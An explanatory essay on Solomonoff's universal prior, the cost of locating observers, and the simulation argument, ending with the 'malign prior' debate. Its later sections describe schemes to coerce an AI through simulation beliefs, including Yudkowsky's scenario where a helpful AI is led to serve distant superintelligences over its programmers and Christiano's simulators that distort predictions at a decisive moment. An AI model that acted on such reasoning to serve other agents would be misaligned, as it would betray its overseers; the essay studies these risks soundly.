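# Simplicity priors and the probability of being simulated

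## How a simplicity prior weighs hypotheses

A prior is the probability a reasoner assigns to a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. A simplicity prior assigns more probability to hypotheses with short descriptions than to those with long ones. It is one mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The best-known simplicity prior comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to measure a description by the length of a computer program. His scheme, Solomonoff induction, covers every pattern a computer could produce, and some theorists treat it as an ideal for judging practical prediction methods.

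A person's observations could come from the physical world they appear to come from, or from a computer in some quite different world whose owners feed the person those observations. This is awkward for the scheme because both accounts fit everything the person has seen, so their relative probability depends on the prior. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a list from an online forum, includes the question of what the method implies about the Simulation Argument, which holds that people like us may well live in a computer simulation. The answer depends on how long each account is when written as a program, and therefore on how one measures that length.

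### Programs and their weights

A program here is a finite string of zeros and ones. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers; an ordinary programming language defines one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a number made of one thousand nines with one made of one thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the nines, but no program for the random digits is much shorter than one that spells them all out.

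To get from lengths to probabilities, imagine feeding the machine coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips happen to spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^−n. The universal prior of x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts a program only up to the bit at which it has printed x, so it doesn't also count longer programs that begin with the same bits. This keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024 and twenty by just over a million, but the weight never reaches zero.

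When a hypothesis involves chance, its program computes a probability for each string instead of printing one definite string. Such a hypothesis gets the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that mixing hypotheses this way and feeding a machine coin flips are equivalent definitions, though the two may not give exactly the same numbers.

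Prediction is then ordinary conditional probability. After observing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Suppose the string so far is 010101 and, for simplicity, that only three programs print it. Program A is 5 bits long and prints 0 next. Programs B and C are 8 and 10 bits long, and both print 1 next. The programs' weights are 32/1,024, 4/1,024 and 1/1,024, so the probability of a 0 is 32/37, or about 86%. If the next bit is a 1, A is ruled out, and B is four times as probable as C.

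B and C started at those same odds. In general, as long as two programs agree on everything observed, their odds stay where the prior put them, however much data comes in. The procedure averages the predictions of all the programs that fit the data, weighted by their probabilities, and never selects one as true. Among these programs, one that describes the world wrongly gets the same weight as one of the same length that describes it correctly.

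Nobody can carry out the procedure exactly, because some programs run forever without printing their next bit and no general method can identify them all in advance. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, the predictions are computable only in the limit, meaning that successive approximations converge on the right value but we can't tell how close they are. Researchers have looked for computable substitutes, such as the speed prior, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length.

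### What the error bound covers

The case for trusting the universal prior rests on a theorem that bounds its errors. If a K-bit program generates the observations of a world without chance, that program alone contributes 2^−K to M(x) for every initial stretch x of the true sequence. M(x) therefore never falls below 2^−K, however long x is. M(x) is also, in effect, the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each true bit, so only a limited number of those probabilities can be small. The amounts by which they fall short of one add up, over all time, to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 K. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 693.

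A cruder version is that the predictor can give the true bit a probability of one half or less at most K times, because the product at least halves each time.

When the world involves chance, Rathmanner and Hutter give the same limit, K × ln 2, for the expected total of a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. Solomonoff proved the first result of this type fourteen years after his original proposal, according to Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The result assumes only that a computable process generates the data.

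The theorem limits the total error over infinitely many predictions, but not when the errors occur. A predictor may get a billion bits right, miss the next one badly, and still be far within the limit. This matters a great deal to someone who faces a single irreversible decision, though hardly at all to someone who predicts the weather every day and can tolerate a bad week. The theorem guarantees nothing about any prediction that the person facing the single decision can identify in advance. Leike and Hutter mention the related problem that if the shortest program for the sequence has more bits than the agent will ever observe, the bound is compatible with a mistake at every step.

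Sterkenburg doubts that the theorem vindicates simplicity. The proof assumes only that the true hypothesis starts with some positive weight w, which limits the total error to ln(1/w). A prior that ranked hypotheses by something other than simplicity would also converge, as long as it gave each of them some weight. The doubt is especially strong when two rival programs print the same observations. Both lead to the same predictions, so the theorem gives no reason to believe the shorter one.

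### Laws, starting conditions and locating cost

A physical theory alone does not predict what a particular observer will see. According to Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, such a prediction requires, leaving chance aside, the starting conditions of the universe, the laws that carry each state into the next, and the observer's position. To avoid arguments about human minds, he uses a video camera as the observer. One program, q, computes the whole history of the universe. Another, s, takes that history as input and extracts the camera's recording. Among theories that reproduce the recording so far, he selects the one with the smallest length(q) + length(s).

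The length of s is the locating cost: the bits needed to specify where in a computed world the data stream lies and how to read it. (Other writers call s a bridge rule, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later made such rules central to her diagnosis of the whole problem.)

A simplicity prior that didn't count the information needed to locate our universe in a theory's output would favor absurd theories. For example, a tiny program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe. But using the string for prediction requires knowing where in it our universe begins, and Hutter points out that specifying the place takes as much information as specifying the universe itself. The information needed to specify the location therefore cancels out what the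 program saves by not specifying the laws of physics.

He guesses that ten pages of code, about 20,000 bytes, would be enough to specify the laws of the universe as physicists describe it (the standard model of particle physics together with gravity), and that the shortest possible program might be a tenth of that length, or about 16,000 bits. Picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, very roughly 3 × 10^22, takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion another 33. Picking out one person therefore takes 111 bits in total, far fewer than specifying the laws.

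These numbers are right only if stars, planets and people are already in numbered lists. A program that computes a universe from its laws produces only the raw state of that universe, perhaps the values of a few fields at every point, so s would have to contain instructions for recognising a star, a planet and a person in it. Alternatively, s could give coordinates, which Hutter expects to take somewhat more bits but still very few. As a rough check, dividing the observable universe into cubic millimetres and its history into milliseconds gives about 10^110 cells, and specifying one of them takes about 366 bits.

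Even that only specifies a point in space and time. A camera on Earth moves with the planet, so s has to track it. It must then locate the right wire or memory chip inside the camera, specify which voltages count as one and which as zero, and read the pixels in the order in which the camera stores them. None of this follows from the laws, which don't single out any particular camera or planet. Locating the data might take a few hundred bits or several thousand. Any figure is a guess, and much of the later dispute is about how to estimate it.

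### A gap of ten bits

Together, q and s form the direct program, which computes the agent's actual world and reads the agent's actual sensor. A competing simulator program computes another world whose inhabitants deliberately produce the same input stream. That world's laws may be far shorter than ours. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, as an example of a lawful universe that takes very few bits to specify. The inhabitants and their computers add nothing to the program's length if they arise from the laws on their own, and the universal prior does not penalize the time this takes. But like the direct program, a simulator program needs bits to specify a location, in this case the place in its world where the inhabitants put their output.

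Here is a comparison with invented lengths, in bits.

| | Direct program | Simulator program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 500 | 300 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 60 |
| Locating cost | 400 | 650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The weights are 2^−1,000 for the direct program and 2^−1,010 for the simulator program. Only their ratio matters, and it is 2^10, so the direct program is favored by 1,024 to 1. If no other programs fit the data, the simulator program has a probability of 1/1,025, just under 0.1%.

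Suppose that locating the simulators' output takes 630 bits instead of the 650 assumed in the table. The simulator program is then 990 bits long, ten bits shorter than the direct program, so the simulation hypothesis has a probability of about 99.9%. Changing one very uncertain entry by about 3% moves the hypothesis from negligible to almost certain.

The number of programs matters as well as their length, because M(x) adds up the weights of all programs that print x. If 1,024 different simulator programs of 1,010 bits each print the same stream, their combined weight equals that of the single 1,000-bit direct program, and the odds of being simulated are even.

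The reversed case also illustrates the gap in the error bound. Suppose the direct program, at 1,000 bits, is the true one, and the 990-bit simulator program copies the real data for years, then prints a false bit at one moment that its inhabitants care about. Until that moment the two programs agree, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simulators, and the predictor gives the true bit a probability of about 0.1%. The shortfall at that step is 0.999, well within the lifetime total of 693 that the theorem allows. Observing the true bit rules out the simulator program, and prediction then continues smoothly, but the one error still matters if something important depended on that bit.

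### The choice of machine

These lengths all depend on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much they can differ. If a c-bit program makes machine U imitate machine V, then anything with an n-bit program on V has a program of at most n + c bits on U, consisting of the imitator followed by the original program. The constant c depends only on the two machines, so complexities measured on U and V differ by at most a fixed amount.

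A few hundred bits can decide a comparison between two hypotheses, though they are negligible when compressing a large archive. If each machine needs 100 bits to imitate the other, switching machines can shift the gap between a direct program and a simulator program by up to 200 bits, and in the example above the comparison depended on only ten. Sterkenburg warns that the phrase "up to a constant" is not innocuous for this sort of reason. For a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to it can be anything, depending on which machines one picks.

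Defenders of the scheme usually reply that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this reply is in tension with another common one, that computable approximations can stand in for the uncomputable prior. The reply has a more basic problem in the case of simulators, because convergence concerns predictions and depends on data that eliminate programs, and data on which the two programs agree cannot eliminate either of them.

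The other response is to require a natural machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, but they regard this as a philosophical nuisance, since such a machine would need the string built into it. They suggest calling a machine natural if a short program on some agreed reference machine can interpret it. They also admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to do without a reference machine. He weighted universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a distribution that would stay stable under this weighting, but none exists.

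A lemma in their paper shows how much freedom the choice leaves. Giving any computable hypothesis 99.9% of the weight and sharing out the remaining 0.1% according to any universal prior produces another universal prior, with its own error bound. If the weights are computable, a theorem that Sterkenburg presents implies that some universal machine yields this new prior. The favoured hypothesis can be either that the agent lives in a simulation or that it does not.

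The problem is worse for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. The standard model of an acting agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is an ideal agent that places a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Neither AIXI nor its prior is computable, and no invariance theorem is known for AIXI.

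Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior for AIXI. They start with any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a small number ε. They then define an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Their new universal prior gives this environment 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary mixture. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departing from the policy means zero reward forever, so it expects less than 0.01 from any departure. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it follows the policy, it never sees evidence that could distinguish this environment from the ordinary mixture, so it remains 99% sure.

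The policy can be foolish. In a task that rewards correctly predicted bits, an agent with a dogmatic prior can keep predicting only every third bit correctly, even though random guessing would get about half of them right.

Requiring short interpreters does not clearly exclude the machine behind a dogmatic prior either. Leike and Hutter estimate that the ordinary machine can run on the dogmatic one with log2(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the number of extra bits grows with the complexity of the policy, which is very low for a policy such as "always do nothing". They conclude that such machines should count as unnatural, but also that requiring short interpreters in both directions only pushes the choice back to the reference machine.

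## Counting copies or counting bits, 1990 to 2016

Philosophers appealed to simplicity to answer worries about deception long before anyone measured hypotheses in bits. Someone who explains experience by an evil demon or a mad scientist has to describe both the deceiver and the world he imitates, so the ordinary explanation looks shorter. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, traces this reply to John Locke in 1690 and lists Bertrand Russell among its later defenders.

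### The deceiver as an extra

Vogel's *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990) gave the reply one of its best-known modern forms. The hypothesis of a bare demon explains very little. Reynolds (2012) asks why alien scientists would want him to seem to see books and papers, when the ordinary explanation is that he left them on his desk. The skeptic can fix this by supposing that the deceiver runs a computer with a record for every object and rules for the records that match the laws governing the objects. This hypothesis explains the same things as the ordinary one, but Vogel argues that it needs an extra rule. Two solid objects can't occupy the same place, because of what it is to occupy a place, but two computer records can hold the same coordinates unless the deceiver's system includes a rule against it. Hasan's *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (2018) continues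 this defense and argues that a world of objects in space best explains why visual experience has spatial content.

The argument applies only partly to programs, because a deceiver who arises from a program's laws adds nothing to its length, and he works out any rule about coordinates himself. The deceiver is more clearly an added element if he lives under the same laws as we do. The direct program and the simulator program then start with the same laws and differ only in what they locate. The computer scientist Wei Dai returned to this comparison in 2025.

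Bradley concludes that even where deception does add complexity, simplicity favors the real world only slightly. He imagines simulated people who build simulations of their own, whose inhabitants do the same, without limit. Complexity has a lowest level but no highest one, and the probabilities must add up to one, so he gives the most probability to a world with no simulations and less to each further layer. These constraints don't determine how fast the probabilities fall. They could be 5%, 4.75%, about 4.5% and so on, each 95% of the one before. The world without simulations would then be more probable than any single alternative, but the alternatives together would have a probability of 95%.

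The universal prior does fix the rate, provided one knows how many bits each layer adds. If each layer needs k more bits than the last, the simulated layers together have 1/(2^k − 1) times the weight of the unsimulated world. This ratio is 1 for k = 1 and about a thousandth for k = 10.

### Bostrom's count of observers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument depends on the number of observers, not on simplicity. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, published in a philosophy journal in 2003, Bostrom (2001) argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilizations that could run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

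Suppose that one civilization in a thousand becomes able to simulate histories like its own, that one in a thousand of those is interested in doing so, and that each interested civilization runs a billion such simulations. There would then be a thousand simulated histories for every real one, and about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours would live in simulations. Bostrom adds a principle of indifference, under which someone who can't tell which of these people they are should assign equal probability to being each one.

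The astronomer David Kipping thinks that popular versions of the argument forget the first two possibilities. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combines them into one hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does. Under the second hypothesis, one original civilization runs λ simulations. A fraction p of those go on to run λ simulations each, and so on for G generations in all. The number of simulated realities is

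N = λ + pλ² + p²λ³ + … + p^(G−2) λ^(G−1).

With λ = 10, p = 1/2 and three generations, N is 10 + 50 = 60. An inhabitant who knew that simulations existed would have 1 chance in 61 of living in the original reality. One who doesn't know has to average over the two hypotheses. Kipping gives each a prior probability of one half. Both predict with certainty that a thinking being will find itself in some reality or other, so that observation leaves them where they were. The probability of living in the original reality is therefore

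1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)),

which is 50.8% in the example and stays above 50% however large N becomes. The figure changes little if one also takes into account that we haven't yet run any such simulations. If we ever did, we would know that the first hypothesis was false, and our chance of being the original would fall to 1 in 6 in the example and much lower with more generations.

Kipping's 50% comes entirely from the prior. If the prior probability that simulations exist is q, the probability of being in one is q × N/(N + 1), which is close to q when N is large. He remarks that even odds may be too high for the simulation hypothesis, because a model with nested realities is far more complex, but he doesn't quantify the penalty. A penalty of ten bits, the gap in the earlier example, would lower the probability of being in a simulation to about 0.1%.

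Others would dispute that our existence leaves the odds unchanged. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in one's situation if it were true. If every reality held the same number of people, a hypothesis with 61 realities would gain a factor of 61 over a hypothesis with one, turning Kipping's even odds into 61 to 1 in favor of simulations.

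The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2022 that counting observers inside our ordinary picture of the world can't show that we are simulated. People who make the usual argument add a future full of simulations to that picture and then ask where in it we are. Carlsmith replied that we can often tell. Suppose a trustworthy sign says that someone has created nine simulated squid people and one unsimulated human. A person who sees that he has hands rather than tentacles knows that he is the human, even though he is outnumbered. Our descendants' simulations of the past would differ less starkly from the real past, but they would still differ, since many details would be lost. If none of them contains the exact row of books on Carlsmith's shelf, nobody in them shares his observations.

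He admits this feels like a cheat, but he thinks a better version of the argument survives it. Anyone who accepts the ordinary picture should also consider worlds with a similar structure in which a simulation does contain that exact row of books. If such worlds were about as probable beforehand, seeing the books does nothing to rule them out. But this version depends on a claim about how probable different worlds were before the evidence, so counting people within one world isn't enough.

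### Weighing observers by program length

Wei Dai had already proposed a rule that supplies such a prior and applies it directly to observers. According to a wiki page on the rule, *UDASSA*, he first proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which everything possible exists. The programmer Hal Finney wrote the fullest early statement of it, *UD + ASSA* (2005). The name UDASSA combines "universal distribution", another name for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption".

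That assumption is about observer-moments, which Finney's later *Summary of UDASSA* defines as pieces of conscious experience too short to contain any perceptible change. Under UDASSA, one should think of one's present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal prior. Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe where observers evolve and another that selects the observer. Hutter makes the same division for his video camera, and it applies equally to an observer made of cells and to one that runs on a computer.

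The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later arrived at the same rule. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), he proposes applying a simplicity prior directly to experiences, rather than following the usual practice of choosing a universe by simplicity and then counting the people in it by some other rule. Wei Dai commented that Christiano's rule had been his own main approach until he gave it up.

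### A trillion copies and forty bits

Finney held that copies count, even exact ones. How much they count depends on what it costs to single one out.

Suppose an n-bit program describes a world and locates a hall in it where a trillion identical computers run the same mind. To print that mind's experiences, the program must also specify which computer to read. Numbering a trillion computers takes log2(10^12) bits, or about 40, so each copy has a program of about n + 40 bits and a weight of about a trillionth of 2^−n. Together, the trillion copies weigh about 2^−n, which is what a single copy would weigh if the hall held only one computer, since the program would then need no number.

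Wei Dai described a smaller case in posts from 2007, which he later collected in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A mad scientist has uploaded someone's mind to a computer. He rolls a fair ten-sided die, makes 90 more copies of the mind if it lands on 0, and then asks whether it did. Across the ten possible rolls there are 100 minds, and 91 of them exist if the die lands on 0, so counting minds gives that roll a probability of 0.91. One commenter objected that the universal prior should still give 0.1, because specifying one of the copies takes an extra log2(90) bits, about 6.5, which cancels the effect of there being more copies.

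Copies do add weight if a program needs no more bits to find each one than it would need to find a lone copy. Suppose the shortest way to find a mind is to give its coordinates, which takes the 366 bits calculated earlier for the observable universe. One mind then gets 2^−366 of its world's weight. A trillion minds scattered through space, each with its own coordinates, together get about 2^−326, because a random address is a trillion times as likely to hit one of them. Christiano means cases like this when he writes that two simulations of a brain generally put twice as much probability on its experiences as one does.

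This gain is limited because the weights of all the locators that can follow a given description of a world add up to at most one, for the same reason that the weights of whole programs do. Making copies can therefore cancel the penalty for the locator's length, but it can't make up for bits used to describe the laws or the starting conditions.

The simulators in the earlier example, whose program was ten bits too long, could make the odds even by running 1,024 copies, provided 650 bits were enough to locate each one. If 650 bits located only the hall, the copies wouldn't improve their odds. So a large number of simulations isn't enough by itself. The essay *Dreams of AIXI* holds that if computing power keeps growing exponentially, AIXI's reasoning implies that we almost certainly live in a simulation. By the calculation above, that follows only if the growth also allows simulated minds to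 be located with few bits.

Christiano applies the rule to a computer two atoms thick that runs a mind and then splits lengthwise into two working computers, each one atom thick. The number of copies doubles, but he expects each copy to take about one more bit to specify, so the total weight stays the same. He likes this result because it spares him from having to say when during the split a second person appears. The rule also implies that a mind on a thicker computer has more weight, though the mind would notice no difference.

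### Objections to the rule

Carlsmith examined UDASSA in 2021. He is open to the universal prior as a model of ideal reasoning, but doubts that it helps much with the question of who one is. He grants that it handles infinite populations. Its weights shrink as the locators get longer, so they can add up to one across an infinite population, which equal weights above zero cannot do.

The drawback is that some people count for more than others for no evident reason. Suppose someone wakes once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and that the shortest locator uses the room number in binary. Room 2 then needs two digits (10) instead of one. On the machine in Carlsmith's example, an extra digit divides the weight by three, so the sleeper should be 75% sure of being in Room 1. He should then accept a bet that pays $30 in Room 1 and costs $70 in Room 2, since it seems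 to be worth $5 on average. But he accepts it in both rooms, so he loses $40 overall.

Carlsmith also complains that nobody knows what the shortest locator is. In one of his cases, God flips a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. The self-indication assumption gives heads a probability of 10%. A rule that treats the observer as a random member of whichever population exists gives 50%. UDASSA can give either answer. If locators are coordinates of equal length, there are nine times as many of them for tails, and heads gets 10%. If the shortest locator amounts to "pick a person at random", heads gets 50%. Carlsmith adds hats, pigeons and prime-numbered doors to the example, any of which might give somebody a shorter locator. He worries that people guess at the locator that supports the conclusion they already wanted. The same worry applies to the trillion-copy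 calculation, whose result depends on assuming a hall with numbered computers.

Wei Dai had given up the rule for other reasons. He saw no universal machine uniquely suited to defining the weights, and he noted that computable structures are only a small part of mathematics. He also came to think that probabilities of being one observer or another were the wrong thing to calculate. In the die puzzle, the scientist will support the captive's family if the guess is right. Even granting the figure of 0.91, Dai would answer that the die did not land on 0, because that answer gets the family its money in nine outcomes out of ten, however many copies each outcome contains.

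### Simulating an AI to influence it

If an agent bases its choices on what is at stake in each situation it might be in, others can influence it by creating some of those situations. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using this against a hostile AI. People would promise that, if they built a friendly AI, they would have it run a copy of the hostile AI they might have built instead. The copy would receive the observations the hostile AI would have had. If the copy spared humanity, it would get much of what it wanted, and if it attacked, people would shut it down. A real hostile AI would know of the promise and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

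Nelson worked this out for a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, on a blog that includes the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Alice and Bob toss a coin for the right to build an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, and Bob would build AIXI by mistake. Alice promises that, if she wins, her AI will simulate the AIXI that Bob would have built. If AIXI takes over the world without regard for people, it can expect a reward of 1 outside a simulation and 0 inside Alice's. If it takes over but leaves people reasonable freedom, it can expect 0.999 in either case. AIXI therefore does better by leaving people that freedom if it assigns a probability above 0.001 to being in the simulation.

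Nelson turns this into a comparison of program lengths. Both programs describe the same world up to the coin toss, and the toss adds the same number of bits to each. They differ mainly in how they locate AIXI, which one might identify as the first powerful AI ever to exist and the other as the second. Since 0.001 is about 2^−10, the promise still works if the simulator program is up to about ten bits longer than the other. A single copy is enough, so the cancellation between the number of copies and the bits needed to index them is no obstacle.

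About two months later, Nelson came across a 2004 paper in which the philosopher Adam Elga puts a human villain, Dr. Evil, in a similar position. Dr. Evil learns of a duplicate who will be tortured unless he surrenders, and can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concludes that a rational Dr. Evil would give in, though he isn't entirely comfortable with that. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not give in.

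He thought his own scheme would probably fail as well. An AI might destroy the world before it considered the possibility of a simulation, or its makers might have built in the axiom that its world is real. Its goals might also refer only to things outside any simulation, in which case rewards inside one would be worthless to it. The version of AIXI in his example would also have to be able to compute what Alice's AI will do, because it treats anything it can't compute as zero reward. He still thought the scheme worth trying, given what was at stake.

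Bostrom named the effect anthropic capture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has a reason to do what it thinks the simulators want, even if no simulators exist. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi traces the idea back to Nelson and proposes a better deal for the AI, in which a future civilization with many planets would give ten of them to any simulated AI that had spared the Earth. By sparing the Earth, an AI that wants as much matter as possible loses one planet if it is in reality and gains ten if it is simulated, so sparing it is the better choice if the probability of being simulated is above 1/11, or about 9%.

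The alignment researcher Nate Soares objected that the futures in which humanity succeeds might have far too little weight to make this trade work. If success depended on 75 even-odds quantum events all going the right way, its weight would be 2^−75, and the successful futures would struggle to secure even one star for the others. Matolcsi thinks the chance of success is much larger. He adds that one could also measure that chance from two hundred years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

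### The exchange on Arbital

Powerful AIs could also use this method. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered this possibility in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI alignment. In his scenario, the simulators are powerful AIs elsewhere in the universe, and the target is a helpful AI that people have built to work out what its programmers really want. Such an AI cares about the causes of what it senses, such as the people whose typing reaches it as keystrokes. If it comes to believe that a distant superintelligence is simulating it, then the most probable cause of the keystrokes is that superintelligence, and the AI may start to serve it instead of the programmers.

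Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions. First, the AI must reason about the causes of its sensations as a physical part of the world would, which he calls naturalized induction. Second, it must think it likely that distant superintelligences care about what happens in our part of the universe and that they use a logical decision theory, meaning they choose as if they were determining what every accurate model of them predicts. Third, its goals must be ones that false or planted beliefs about its surroundings can redirect.

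The superintelligences would use a little computing power and might gain control of everything the AI could ever reach. They never need to contact the AI, because the harm comes from the AI's own model of them. Yudkowsky advised preventing an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless it is meant to act with full autonomy.

Christiano replied in the comments that keeping a sophisticated AI from considering ideas that humans can think of seemed futile, and that he expected simpler remedies to work. If the AI makes only a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, its overseers can correct them and limit the damage. He conceded that this was still a very hard constraint, since every prediction system could make the same mistake at once and continue until a human stepped in. In a worse case, an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation could make tens of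 thousands of mistakes. Christiano would call that a failure of learning, because a competent AI should have learned to act as if it isn't in a simulation after being wrong a hundred times.

AIXI would have this ability, he argued, because its mixture includes every computable predictor, and some fairly simple ones predict as if the simulation argument were wrong. One could debate whether AIXI assigns a simulation a probability of 50% or 99.999%, but not a figure with more than twenty nines. For example, suppose a program that predicts the ordinary world will continue is 17 bits longer than one that predicts the simulators will reveal themselves. The odds then start at about 131,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, or 99.999%. If the simulation program gives a 50% chance that the simulators will interfere on any given day, each uneventful day halves those odds, and they are even after 17 days.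 But uneventful days give no such protection against a simulator program that, like the earlier 990-bit one, departs from the ordinary prediction only at one decisive moment.

Yudkowsky questioned whether the belief was an error. Suppose the AI will give way only if it correctly forecasts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies of it. They would then have good reason to run them, since simulating an early AI would take very little of their computing power. Almost every AI with those experiences would be right to think itself simulated, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave this one in place.

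Christiano had said that calling such beliefs true or false presupposes too much philosophy. He thought the learning failure was giving every observer the same probability. An AI that does this will put the odds that it is simulated at a million to one once it believes that a million simulated copies of it exist. For an AI that weighs programs by length, a million copies shift the odds by at most 20 bits, and not at all if it takes 20 bits to specify which copy it is. This AI would still conclude that it was in a simulation if the simulators' program were much shorter than the direct one before copies were counted. Christiano argued in 2016 that this might be the case.

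## Christiano's argument of 2016

Christiano made his case in a 2016 blog post titled *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He considered someone who uses the universal prior, with unlimited computing time, to predict a real stream of data and bases valuable decisions on the predictions. He thought the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far, would then consist of programs that compute another world whose inhabitants produce the stream on purpose. Most of these inhabitants would predict the data accurately until it suited them to distort a prediction.

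Later writers call a prior malign if it gives much of its weight to such programs. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the online forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on the subject, the earliest from June 2018. The worry is older than the 2016 post. Arbital's article about distant superintelligences, last edited in March 2016, credits Christiano with noticing the security problem, and he replied there that it had probably been clear to Wei Dai and others before he wrote about it. In the Arbital scenario, superintelligences run a great many copies of the target AI, whereas the 2016 argument needs only one short program and so depends heavily on how short that program can be.

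### The camera and the detour

In Christiano's example, somebody builds a camera for an AI in 2020. The AI records a sequence of bits from the camera and conditions the universal prior on it. Like Hutter's video camera, this one takes many bits to locate. Christiano expected the direct program to take far fewer bits than an existing compression algorithm does, but enough that a shorter program could produce the same sequence indirectly.

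*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an invented programming language, python^10, to illustrate how a detour can be shorter. A programmer must type every letter and digit ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks, so a 1,000-letter program takes 10,000 letters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. Typing exec takes 40 letters in python^10, and the original program can then follow in quotation marks at its normal length, for a total of 1,040 letters (ignoring punctuation). For nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program starts with exec.

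In Christiano's argument, a world with intelligent inhabitants has the same role as exec. Such a world takes few bits to describe, and its inhabitants may be better than a random program at picking out streams like the camera's. The python^10 example shows only that such indirect descriptions are possible. In the rest of the argument, Christiano has to explain why the inhabitants would be better at picking out these streams and why they would try to.

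### A short program for a world with life

Christiano imagined specifying a huge universe with simple laws and running it for a very long time. He thought it quite likely that life with preferences would appear somewhere and gradually spread until it controlled most of the universe. He called these beings consequentialists, meaning that they have preferences and act to fulfil them, whatever moral theory they hold.

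He expected such a universe to fit into a Turing machine with only two to four internal states. A Turing machine is a simple idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The instructions for one with four states and four symbols form a table with 16 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry gives a symbol to write (2 bits), a direction to move (1 bit) and a next state (2 bits), so the table takes 80 bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* similarly guesses that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading out the result might together take 16 bytes (128 bits), within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

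The starting pattern is the weakest part of these estimates. Some very small machines can carry out any computation, so intelligent beings could exist in them, but it doesn't follow that any would arise from a short starting pattern.

The inhabitants must also want to influence the prior. Christiano admitted that it's very hard to predict what a civilization will do. He thought it easier to set a lower limit on the chance that it does a particular thing it has a plausible motive to do, since we can study our own civilization from the inside. If one civilization in a thousand adopts the plan, this reduces the simulators' weight in the prior by only about ten bits. He thought the true chance was considerably higher.

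### Finding the output channel

Every program of this type has an output channel, the part of the computed world whose state the program prints as its prediction. Nobody tells the inhabitants of that world where the channel is, but Christiano thought they could guess well enough.

The inhabitants first work out the complete laws and starting conditions of their universe. Christiano thought human physicists would probably do the same for ours within the next billion years. The inhabitants then look through the languages someone might use to write programs, such as Turing machines and cellular automata (grids of cells like the Game of Life), and note those in which their own universe has a short description. For each of these languages, they list the ways someone might extract bits from their universe, giving simpler ways more weight. Finally, they take control of the simplest ones and use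 them to send their predictions.

In a cellular automaton that starts with a single live cell, one very simple method is to keep reading that cell. Printing the cell's value is simpler than printing its opposite, so the inhabitants would write their message uninverted. Life arises late, so a channel is useful to them only if the reading also starts late. A late start can be specified briefly, because even an enormous number can have a short description, such as 10^(10^100).

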